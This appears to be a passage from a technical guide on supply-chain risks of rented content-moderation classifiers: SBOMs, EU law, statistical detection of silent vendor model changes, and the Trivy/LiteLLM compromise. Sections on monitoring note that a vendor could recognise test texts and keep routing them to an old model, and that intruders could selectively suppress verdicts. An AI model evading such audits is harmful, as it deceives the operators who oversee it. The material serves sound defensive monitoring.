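If an operator uses Cloudflare's built-in classifier, a downloaded copy of Llama Guard 3 8B can serve as a backup during a Cloudflare outage, but it will miss much the same messages. If the tutoring chatbot and its classifier both come from OpenAI and stop at once, the shared dependency is harmless because there are no replies to check. It becomes a problem if the service switches the chatbot to another company while the classifier is still down.

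To find shared suppliers, the operator can list the suppliers in each vendor's chain and look for names that appear on both lists. It should do this before paying for the second vendor.

### What goes into a software bill of materials

Software companies already have a standard format for such lists, the software bill of materials (SBOM). Current practice began with US Executive Order 14028, which required federal agencies to define what a usable SBOM contains, according to FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the first definition in July 2021, with seven data fields. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced it on 29 July 2026 with a version containing 17 fields.

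| | Fields kept from 2021 | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About each component | Name; version; producer (formerly "supplier"); identifiers; dependency relationship | Hash value; hash algorithm; licence |
| About the list itself | Author; timestamp | Author's signature; version of the list; format name; format version; tool name; tool version; generation context |

The dependency relationship records which component contains which, so that software can assemble the entries into a tree. The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, because each stage can produce a different list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who has the file can check that it is the one listed.

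CISA replaced "supplier" with "producer" because people disagreed about how to treat distributors. Under the new wording, Meta is the producer of Cloudflare's built-in classifier, although the operator gets it from Cloudflare. The agencies also want the list to include each component's own components, and a new list with every release.

Two file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are in wide use, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with other tools. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AI bills of materials, shows how to describe a model in CycloneDX. The model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", with an attached model card that describes how it was trained, and each training dataset is a separate component of type "data". SPDX has had dedicated fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX also has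 a separate list for services, which can record each service's provider, its internet address and the data sent there. An operator who rents a classifier needs this list most, because the operator has no model file to describe.

### Government guidance for AI systems

CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for AI SBOMs in June 2025 (BSI, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 12 May 2026, they followed it with a list of 50 minimum elements in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

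Several elements of the G7 list suit a rented classifier well. The model description includes the earlier model from which the developer made the current one, so an operator can spot a shared base model. One element covers calls to outside services, and another covers how the system uses data, including whether the vendor logs requests or uses them to improve its model. The G7 list also allows several producers for one model, while CISA's general list allows only one per component. A G7 entry can therefore name both the company that trained the base model and the one that adapted it.

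But the G7 agencies were writing about cybersecurity, so their performance group covers resistance to manipulation, uptime and speed. None of the 50 elements is specifically for recall, the false positive rate or the threshold, so an operator has to add those itself. The agencies also considered an element for how much the AI system decides on its own. They thought it could help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may handle the question differently. An operator could usefully record whether a verdict blocks a message outright or sends it to staff.

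### One entry, field by field

Here is an entry for the tutoring service's classifier, with invented dates and results. It combines fields from the two government lists with a few others that an operator needs for a classifier.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it | Can anyone outside the vendor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and date of the list | The tutoring company, 1 December 2026 | Operator | Yes |
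| Client library | Name, version and hash from the lock file | Operator | Yes |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, with version and hash | Operator | Yes |
| Service called | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Operator | Yes |
| Data sent | Text of messages and replies; no account details | Operator | Yes |
| Blocking rule | Violence score above 0.4 goes to staff | Operator | Yes |
| Last acceptance test | 3 November 2026: recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | Operator | Yes |
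| Model requested | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | Operator | Yes |
| Model that answers | The same, according to the vendor | Vendor | No |
| Base model | GPT-4o, according to the vendor | Vendor | No |
| Hash of the model's weights | Unknown | Vendor | No |
| Training datasets | Unknown | Vendor | No |
| Last change to the model | September 2024, according to the vendor | Vendor | Only indirectly, by repeated testing |
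| Cloud host and subprocessors | Vendor's list, with the date of download | Vendor | Partly; network addresses can reveal a host |
| Storage and use of messages | Vendor's data policy, with its date | Vendor | No |
| Security certificates | Certificate number and expiry date | Vendor | Yes, with the auditor who issued them |

A developer can fill in the first eight rows in an afternoon, apart from running the acceptance test. These rows are also the most likely to change unnoticed, because any colleague can update a package or edit a threshold, so it is best to generate the package rows automatically at every build.

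A rented model differs most from ordinary software in the hash row. CISA says to enter "unknown" if the list's author can't access the file, and the tutoring company can't. Even if OpenAI supplied a hash, the company would have nothing to compare it with. To connect the hash with the model that answered, it would need an attestation from the machine running the model.

CISA also distinguishes between "unknown" and "withheld". The tutoring company doesn't know what data OpenAI used, so it writes "unknown". If OpenAI wrote the entry and chose not to disclose the data, it should write "withheld". CISA says organisations may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. An operator comparing two vendors can ask both to fill in the lower half of the table, then count the fields each withholds.

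### What the list is good for

SBOMs help most after an incident. Suppose researchers announce that one version of a popular package contains malicious code, and the tutoring company runs 40 separate programs. At 20 minutes each, an engineer would need more than 13 hours to check them by hand. With an SBOM for each program, a search takes seconds. CISA expects SBOMs to improve response times significantly, and recommends combining them with machine-readable security advisories. In one such format, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a producer can state that its product contains the affected component but that the flaw poses no risk there, which saves customers an unnecessary emergency update.

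The same search is of little use if the malicious package is on the vendor's servers. The tutoring company's list doesn't show which packages OpenAI runs, so the company can only use it to find out whom to ask. A vendor that keeps good SBOMs can tell much faster whether it runs the package, so an operator has good reason to ask about them even if the vendor won't share them.

An SBOM also describes software at one moment. Cloud companies may change their software many times a week, and CISA warns that sending customers a new list each time could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically. If a vendor releases new software every working day and sends its list once a year, the list will be about 130 releases old on average. The author's signature proves who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is current.

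A search of vulnerability databases also won't find the failures peculiar to classifiers, because those databases record flaws that an attacker can exploit in a known piece of software. If a retrained model starts missing threats written in teenage slang, no advisory will cover it, and the component list may not change.

### How far to trust a list

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the list is complete. Suppose a program's component list is 95% complete, and over a year researchers announce serious flaws in 40 of the program's components. On average, two of those flaws will be in components missing from the list, and the company will wrongly conclude that it is safe.

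CISA says SBOM tools have improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it offers no measurements to support this. The same document treats checking accuracy and completeness as outside its scope, but suggests that recipients use tools that analyse the finished program to find components missing from the list. That works for a client library or a gateway, but not for a hosted classifier. Checking tools can also make a list seem more reliable than it is. The developer's proposal on GitHub is to check that the minimum fields are present, and a list could pass such a check even if half its entries were wrong.

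An operator can test its own half of the list with fairly little work. It can pick 60 installed packages at random from its servers and look for each one in the software bill of materials (SBOM). Even if all 60 are there, up to about 5% of the installed packages could still be missing from it. The operator can also spend a week logging every outside address its moderation code contacts, then compare the log with the services on the list. An unexpected address may be a forgotten backup vendor, or a library sending usage data to its maker.

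### What the law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) imposes the strongest general duty to produce SBOMs. It requires manufacturers of hardware and software products that connect to a device or network to keep an SBOM in each product's technical documentation. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027, as CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains. The SBOM duty starts on the later date.

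Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning due within 24 hours. A flaw in an outside component does not automatically start the 24-hour period. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), the manufacturer must establish whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. An SBOM helps only with the first question.

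Whether the Act covers a rented classifier depends on how the operator delivers its product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software counts as a product only if users receive it and run it on their side, so the tutoring service is normally outside the Act if students use it only through a web browser. If the company sells a phone app, the app is a product, and the company's own servers count as part of it where the app needs them to perform one of its functions.

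Under the European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026, remote processing is part of the product only if the manufacturer designed and developed it or had it built to order. A standard service that the manufacturer licenses, such as the vendor's classifier, doesn't qualify, but the manufacturer should treat it much like an outside component. The tutoring company should therefore describe the classifier in its technical documentation, assess the risks and check the vendor's security. The Commission also encourages manufacturers to make sure that such vendors tell them about changes. The final guidance of 27 July 2026 keeps this approach, according to SCHUTZWERK, though it is not legally binding.

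Moving the classifier to its own servers would increase the company's duties under the Act. The classifier would probably count as a component of the product, and the company would have to list it in the SBOM.

It is less clear whether the vendor has its own duties under the Act. A service that customers use only over the internet is normally exempt. But DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that if a vendor also supplies software that runs on the customer's machines and works only with the vendor's servers, the software and the service may count as one product. A vendor's client library arguably fits that description. Giving the library away may not exempt it, since Orrick points out that free software can fall under the Act if it helps its publisher earn money from another service. However, customers can usually call a moderation endpoint with ordinary web requests and no library,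 which makes it hard to treat the library and the classifier as a single product.

A separate EU law, the NIS 2 directive, requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage cybersecurity risks. The Commission's draft lets a manufacturer check a provider using evidence of its NIS 2 compliance or a certificate under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. An operator can ask the vendor for either without asking it to reveal its components.

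In the United States, CISA's minimum elements create no new legal duties, but some buyers impose their own requirements. For example, contractors for the Golden Dome missile defence programme will have to list components throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). The G7's list for AI is also voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

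Most operators must negotiate to get a list of a vendor's components. A small tutoring company has little to bargain with when it uses a free endpoint like OpenAI's. It has a better chance with a vendor competing for a paid contract, provided it asks before signing.

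## Detecting changes the vendor does not announce

Suppose the tutoring service measures 90% recall in its acceptance test, and the vendor replaces the model the next morning. The new model returns the same fields as the old one, so the service's code keeps running without errors. If the vendor doesn't tell the operator about the change, it is a *silent update*. An operator can catch larger silent updates by sending the same labelled texts to the classifier every day and comparing the verdicts text by text.

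### Perspective API before and after retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API many times before deciding to close it at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues describe how customers could not stay on an older version and had no changelog. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but warned members that it could not announce all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how unannounced changes to Perspective affected its scores. They took about 99,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset whose makers had scored it with Perspective by September 2020, and scored them again in February 2023. About 10,000 had moved from toxic (a score above 0.5) to non-toxic, and only 232 the other way. The paper gives the net fall in toxic prompts as 49%, but its own counts,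 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. A forum that blocked everything above 0.5 would have blocked about half as many of these texts in 2023 as in 2020, with no change to its own code.

The largest drops in score look like corrected mistakes. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest rises were mostly for texts with compound swear words that the old model had missed. But even when a new model is better, a threshold chosen for the old one can stop working well. Scores for threats shifted about twice as much as scores for toxicity, so an operator who used Perspective mainly to find threats had more to recalibrate.

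The retraining also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, used Perspective to score each model's output when the model was added, so its toxicity figures came from different versions of the classifier. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and the ranking changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. An operator would make the same mistake if it compared this year's flag rate with last year's and attributed a drop to better behavior by its users.

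### Warnings and faults at OpenAI

OpenAI warns customers that policies built on category scores may need recalibration, but the warning includes no dates. In August 2023, OpenAI gave developers one day's notice that the model behind the name "text-moderation-latest" would change, according to *Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on its developer forum. The developer who started the thread had never specified a model and couldn't tell whether the change applied to their requests.

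A fault can have the same effect as an update. According to OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), its moderation endpoint returned incorrect scores for about a day in September 2023 while still answering requests. The incident also affected ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed it by reverting to an earlier version of the service, which suggests that an update had caused the fault. An operator who monitored only failed requests would have missed it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures in AI systems, estimates that silent model changes take from a day to several weeks to detect, and says that monitoring error rates will not reveal them.

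### The case for frequent updates

Vendors have good reasons to keep changing their models. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, the new one scored 42% better on an internal test of 40 languages and improved in 98% of them. It also added two categories for instructions on wrongdoing. In Telugu, its AUPRC, a measure of accuracy, was 6.4 times the old model's. AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu. A tutoring service with Telugu-speaking students would have had strong reason to switch.

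Hartmann and colleagues, who criticise Jigsaw's secrecy, agree that Perspective needed retraining because slurs and coded language keep changing. They object to retraining without version numbers or a record of changes. A vendor can update often and still let customers test each new version before switching to it, although running two versions side by side costs the vendor some money.

A vendor can also make its scores more stable. OpenAI promised in 2024 that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", which would let customers keep their old thresholds after an update. Nobody has been able to test that promise, because OpenAI was still using the September 2024 model in June 2026.

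### Pinning a version

Version pinning means naming an exact version of the model in every request. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists a dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, although Hartmann and colleagues fault OpenAI for offering only "omni-moderation-latest", a name whose underlying model may change. Both names currently lead to the same model, so an operator can switch to the dated one today without changing the verdicts.

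Other vendors differ in how much they tell customers about model changes. Google added a model version field to its text moderation requests in July 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Version history*. Amazon's image moderation service returns the model's version number with each verdict (AWS's *moderationModelVersion*), so an operator can set an alert for when the number changes. Amazon also gave video customers steps for trying version 7 before leaving version 6.1, including a review of the new labels and confidence scores (AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*). Microsoft seems to offer less. According to *Updates to content filtering*, an answer on its support forum, the Azure OpenAI content filter has no public changelog, and Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing the API version.

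Good notice gives customers time and tells them what to look for. In 2021, Google gave users of its text-recognition service 90 days to test a new model and warned them that the distribution of confidence scores would change (Google Cloud's *Service announcements*). The Wikimedia Foundation went further with ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits for vandalism. *New models coming to ORES* (Halfak, 2017) describes how the service published thresholds along with each model's test results. For one model, a threshold of 0.173 gave 90% recall and 0.492 gave 75%. Tools could read these numbers automatically and update their settings whenever a new model arrived. A commercial vendor could do the same, but its thresholds would suit an operator only if the vendor's test data resembled the operator's traffic.

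Pinning a model version is worth doing wherever a vendor allows it, but it doesn't replace testing. A pinned model can still return wrong scores because of a fault in the surrounding software, and the operator needs separate proof that the vendor is running the named version.

### Monitoring with a reference set

A *reference set* is a fixed collection of labelled texts that the operator sends to the classifier repeatedly. The tutoring service already has most of one from its acceptance test, which produced 865 harmful examples and can supply 1,000 harmless messages. It needs another 135 harmful examples to reach 1,000. The service stores every score and flag from the day it accepted the classifier as a baseline, then runs the set every night and compares the results.

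Suppose the classifier flagged 900 of the 1,000 harmful texts on the first day. One night, it misses 60 of those 900 but catches 20 that it used to miss. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flagged now | Missed now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Missed before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Recall on the set has fallen from 90% to 86%. The service now wants to know whether recall has fallen for harmful messages in general, or whether these particular texts happened to suit the old model. McNemar's test answers this using only the 80 texts whose verdict changed. If the two models were equally good, each of those texts would be as likely to move one way as the other, and about 40 would go in each direction. The test statistic is

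(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 40² / 80 = 20

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 100,000 comparisons.

A developer who had kept only the totals would have much weaker evidence. Comparing 900 with 860 as if they came from two separate samples gives a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 × 2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

where 0.88 is the average of the two recalls. The fall of four points is then about 2.8 standard errors (z ≈ 2.8), which chance would produce about once in 170 comparisons. In the item-by-item comparison, z is √20, or about 4.5. The comparison of totals has to allow for the second sample containing harder texts, but here both nights used the same texts.

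At 86% recall, the tutoring service would miss 700 harmful messages a day instead of 500. Allowing for sampling error, the increase could be from about 110 to 290. The daily count of flags would fall by only 1.4%. A rise in false positives is much easier to see. If the false positive rate doubled to 2%, the daily count would jump from 14,450 to 24,400 and reviewers would complain within hours. The harmful half of the reference set is therefore more important than the harmless half.

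**McNemar's test can miss a change of model.** If 40 verdicts change in each direction, the statistic is zero and recall stays the same, even though 8% of the verdicts have changed. The operator should also count all the changed verdicts. It can measure normal variation by running the set ten times in one day. If two or three verdicts usually differ between runs, 80 changes are clear evidence of a new model or a fault.

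Small categories need more texts. Spread evenly over OpenAI's thirteen categories, 1,000 harmful texts leave only 77 in each. The same fall in recall would then mean about five newly missed texts and one or two newly caught ones per category, a difference that could easily be chance. With 300 self-harm texts, the expected numbers are 18 newly missed and 6 newly caught. The statistic is then 6, which chance produces about once in 70 comparisons. A service for teenagers should put most of its texts into the few categories where a miss would do the most damage.

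**Comparing each night's test results with the previous night's can hide a slow decline.** A classifier that lost 0.2 points of recall every night would never trigger an alarm, but after 20 nights it would have lost four points. The baseline should remain the results from the day of acceptance until someone decides to change it.

The 2,000 nightly calls would cost 80 cents a night at Microsoft's 2024 price, and they add only 0.1% to the two million calls the service already makes each day for messages and replies. A weekly run would save almost nothing, and a drop like the one above could then let through 1,400 extra harmful messages before anyone noticed.

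### Tests built for language models

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests for services that generate text. An operator that uses a general language model as its classifier can apply these tests directly, and some of the ideas also work with a service that returns only scores.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for unannounced model changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records these logarithms. They vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request together with other customers' requests, so the test needs more than one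 response.

The test therefore collects several answers at two different times and averages the values for each token. Its statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i at the earlier time, and bᵢ is its average at the later time. Suppose two tokens average −0.20 and −1.90 in the first batch, then −0.26 and −1.70 in the second. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.20, so S is 0.13.

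A permutation test shows whether an S of 0.13 would be unusual if both batches came from the same model. The test pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two batches of the original size, and calculates S for each split. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.13, the original two batches probably came from different models.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method by altering five open models in 58 ways each, for example by adding noise to the weights or training the model slightly further. The method achieved an AUC of 0.915, meaning that comparing the original with an altered model usually gave a higher S than comparing the original with itself. It could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Repeatedly giving the model an algebra exam achieved an AUC of 0.878 and would cost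 $332 a year.

The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. This is only mildly reassuring for OpenAI's moderation customers, because the 19 OpenAI endpoints served language models, and the team had set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, so a small change could have gone unreported. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

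*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes to a model using only the first token of its answer. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. The method searches for inputs where two tokens are almost equally likely to be the model's top choice. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model alternates between the two tokens, but after even a small change it usually returns only one. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One of these matched a public changelog, in which the provider Together AI recorded that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

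Two other tests compare whole answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and count how often they have the same token in the same position. If the sources run the same model, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models behaved differently from the weights Meta had released.

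In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the provider only once. They generate 100 answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the model, score all the answers by how predictable they are under that copy, and note where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The prompts come from real conversations, so a provider would struggle to recognise them as a test. The method detected hidden jailbreak instructions well, but neither it nor the methods it was compared with could reliably detect the mildest compression of two of the three models tested.

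| Method | What it needs | Use with a classifier that returns only scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | The same arithmetic works on category scores |
| Single-token method | One token of output and some near-ties | Texts close to the threshold can play the same role |
| Model Equality Testing | Many whole answers from two sources | Little use, because there is no written answer |
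| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | None, but a local copy of the classifier allows a direct comparison |

Log probability tracking transfers best to moderation classifiers. The operator can replace the tokens with, say, 50 texts and the log probabilities with the classifier's scores. It scores each text ten times before and ten times after a possible change, takes the average gap between the two sets of scores, and runs the same permutation test. This could detect a shift too small to change any flags, and it needs no labels, so it would suit an hourly check. But the result would not show whether the classifier had become better or worse, so an alarm should trigger a run of the full reference set. Chauvin and colleagues tested language models, not moderation endpoints, so an operator would have to try the method on its own vendor's classifier first.

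Texts near the threshold are most useful with services such as Google's Model Armor, which report only a few levels of confidence. A score could shift a long way within one level without the operator seeing it. If the set includes texts on the border between two levels, even a small shift will move some of them across.

An operator using Cloudflare's built-in classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, can download the model, run the same texts through its own copy and compare the verdicts. A difference would not necessarily mean that the vendor's model had changed, because Cloudflare may use different settings.

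### What a reference set can miss

A vendor could recognise a test that sends the same 2,000 texts every night at three o'clock, and if it wanted to hide a change, it could keep sending those texts to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that being caught doing this would damage a vendor's reputation more than making an undisclosed update. The test seems more likely to miss a change by accident. If a gateway stores the answers to repeated requests, it will keep returning the old model's verdicts on the reference set. The operator should turn off this storage for the test and mix the texts into live traffic at random times.

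The vendor might also train on the reference texts. OpenAI builds its training data in a loop that includes de-identified real-world data. If a vendor's training data included the reference texts, recall on that set would rise while recall on new messages stayed the same. The operator could detect the difference with a second labelled set that it sends only once or twice a year.

A change is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If the vendor gives the new model 10% of requests, the expected changes in the example shrink to six newly missed texts and two newly caught ones, and McNemar's statistic falls to 2, which is well within chance. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded at most 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks, according to a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues. Adding up the changed verdicts over several nights makes a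 partial change easier to detect, because a different tenth of the texts will reach the new model each time.

Some alarms will come from harmless changes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Model Equality Testing detected a difference at one provider in every trial, but the provider was only leaving out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%. Frequent testing also produces false alarms by chance. Testing thirteen categories every night means 4,745 tests a year, and at the usual 5% significance level, as many as 237 could raise false alarms. Requiring a McNemar statistic above 15 would reduce that to about one false alarm every two years. The fall from 90% to 86% would still raise an alarm on the full set, but smaller groups of texts would need a larger fall.

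The most serious limitation is that what users write also changes. By 2028, the classifier may still catch 90% of the insults in a reference set from 2026 while missing most of the new ones, and the nightly run will show no problem. Monitoring live traffic helps only if the operator looks at each category separately. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an experiment with news-site comments in date order. A measure of overall change stayed below its alarm level, even though the share of comments attacking someone's identity rose by about three percentage points and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments.

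The tutoring service could label 50 recent harmful messages every month and add them to the set. As in the acceptance test, it should choose some from user reports and random samples. It also has to keep results for old and new messages separate, because harder new messages would lower recall on the combined set even if the classifier hadn't changed.

### What to do after an alarm

The quickest check is to run the set again and look for a cause inside the company. A colleague may have edited a threshold, or a new version of the client library may be truncating long messages. Sending the texts to the vendor without the gateway shows whether the gateway is responsible. The vendor's status page and any version number in the verdict are also worth checking, and all of this takes less than an hour.

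If the change came from the vendor, someone should read the texts whose verdicts changed. There are only 80 in the example. If 45 of the 60 newly missed texts are about self-harm, the service has an urgent problem in one category, and the average fall of four points greatly understates it. If the 60 are mostly mild swearing that the old model flagged unnecessarily, the labels may need correcting more than the classifier does.

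The service can often restore its recall the same day by lowering the threshold. It has the new model's score for every text, so it can find the threshold at which 900 of the 1,000 harmful texts are flagged again. It should then check the false positive rate on the roughly 9,500 harmless messages from the acceptance test, because 1,000 harmless messages are too few to measure a small difference. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. Staff would then review 2,985 more wrong flags a day, which would take about 25 hours and cost about $450. The service would also catch 200 more harmful messages a day, at about $2.24 each. It can decide whether that price is worth paying in each category, as it did when it first set its thresholds.

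Sometimes no reasonable threshold will work, because the new model ranks many harmless texts above harmful ones. The service then has to go back to a pinned version, if the vendor still offers one, or switch to another classifier.

Harmful messages may also have got through before the alarm. If the service stores the scores of its live traffic, it can apply the new threshold to all messages since the last normal test run and send the newly flagged ones to staff, without paying for new calls. With nightly testing, this covers about one day of messages.

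The operator should also report the change to the vendor, with the date, the model name and some of the affected texts. It may not get a useful answer, judging by the replies Chauvin and colleagues received, but a vendor with a fault like OpenAI's in 2023 would want to know. If the change turns out to be a deliberate update, the operator should repeat the acceptance test on fresh messages and choose its thresholds again before replacing the old baseline with the new model's verdicts.

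## Protecting the verdict from a compromised supplier

A vendor usually changes its model to improve it, but an intruder at the vendor, or at any company whose software handles the verdict on its way to the operator, can also change verdicts and has good reason to hide it. In the best-documented supplier attacks of 2026, the intruders sought access keys, and none is known to have altered a moderation verdict. An operator can easily prevent much of the key theft by waiting a day or more before installing new releases and by limiting what each key can access. Altered verdicts are harder to catch, so the operator has to check a sample of all verdicts independently.

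### What an intruder could do

An intruder on the vendor's servers could read every text that customers send, including the tutoring service's two million messages and replies a day.

The intruder could also change verdicts. Lowering every score in one category would affect all customers, and a nightly run of a reference set should reveal it. A narrower change would be harder to detect. Every request carries the operator's key, so software at the vendor or in a gateway could return false verdicts to only one customer. It could also let one group of harassers through by passing any message that contains a certain phrase, or censor users by marking every message that names a particular politician as harmful. A reference set would miss either change unless it happened to contain the phrase or the name.

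Criminals have mostly wanted access keys so far. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that a gateway is a valuable target because it holds many of them. Thieves use stolen accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on LiteLLM gateways and the theft of credentials from exposed AI systems. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access keys for LLMjacking.

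*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The same research found that an attacker who had logged in could take full control of the machine through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, a feature that lets operators write their own safety checks.

| Where the intruder is | Texts within reach | Verdicts within reach | Keys within reach |
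|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | All customers' | All customers', or only chosen ones | The vendor's own |
| A gateway company's servers | All its customers' | All its customers', or only chosen ones | Those its customers have stored there |
| Gateway on the operator's machines | The operator's | The operator's | Those for every AI service the operator uses |
| Client library in the operator's product | The operator's | The operator's | Any that the server can read, including those for cloud accounts and databases |

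### Why an outage is easier to notice

The tutoring service makes about 23 calls a second, so a one-minute outage produces nearly 1,400 errors and sets off an alarm. An altered verdict produces no error, so a false "harmless" is hard to spot among the nearly two million correct ones returned that day.

An intruder who suppresses flags is less likely to be discovered than one who adds them, because users are unlikely to report a missing flag. A student who gets instructions for making a weapon has no reason to complain, and nobody else sees the conversation. Students do complain when their harmless messages disappear.

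### SolarWinds

SolarWinds' customers trusted its digital signature, which proves that a file came from the company. The signature could not protect them once intruders controlled the server on which SolarWinds built its software, because the company then signed the intruders' backdoor along with the rest of the update. The infected updates went out from March 2020, about nine months before researchers discovered the backdoor. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them.

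### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Users install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. In March 2026, anyone who held the project's publishing key could release a new version there. LiteLLM kept that key on the system that tested and built its software. That system also ran Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security.

In late February, an attacker stole a key from the Trivy project. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its keys, but later acknowledged that the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones. On 19 March, according to Trend Micro, a criminal group called TeamPCP used keys that still worked to plant malicious code in Trivy. The group redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the tool that runs Trivy in automated builds, so even a project that had picked a version by its label could receive the malicious code. The normal scan ran afterwards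 and produced its usual output, so users saw nothing wrong. An intruder could alter a vendor's verdicts in the same way.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three of LiteLLM's own practices. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, ran every build step in one shared environment, and stored long-lived publishing keys there. On 24 March, attackers used the stolen publishing key to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 13 minutes apart. The later version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and AI service keys, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's. A researcher found the malware because a bug in it made machines run out of memory. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

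Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, Trend Micro says about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the registry, and its download count is too high for 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. An operator who checked installation logs for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection. In its notice, LiteLLM told users to check a period of more than five hours.

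### LiteLLM again in October

The March attackers bypassed LiteLLM's official release process. Customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its components, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company then rebuilt its release process and began signing its images so customers could verify the images' origin.

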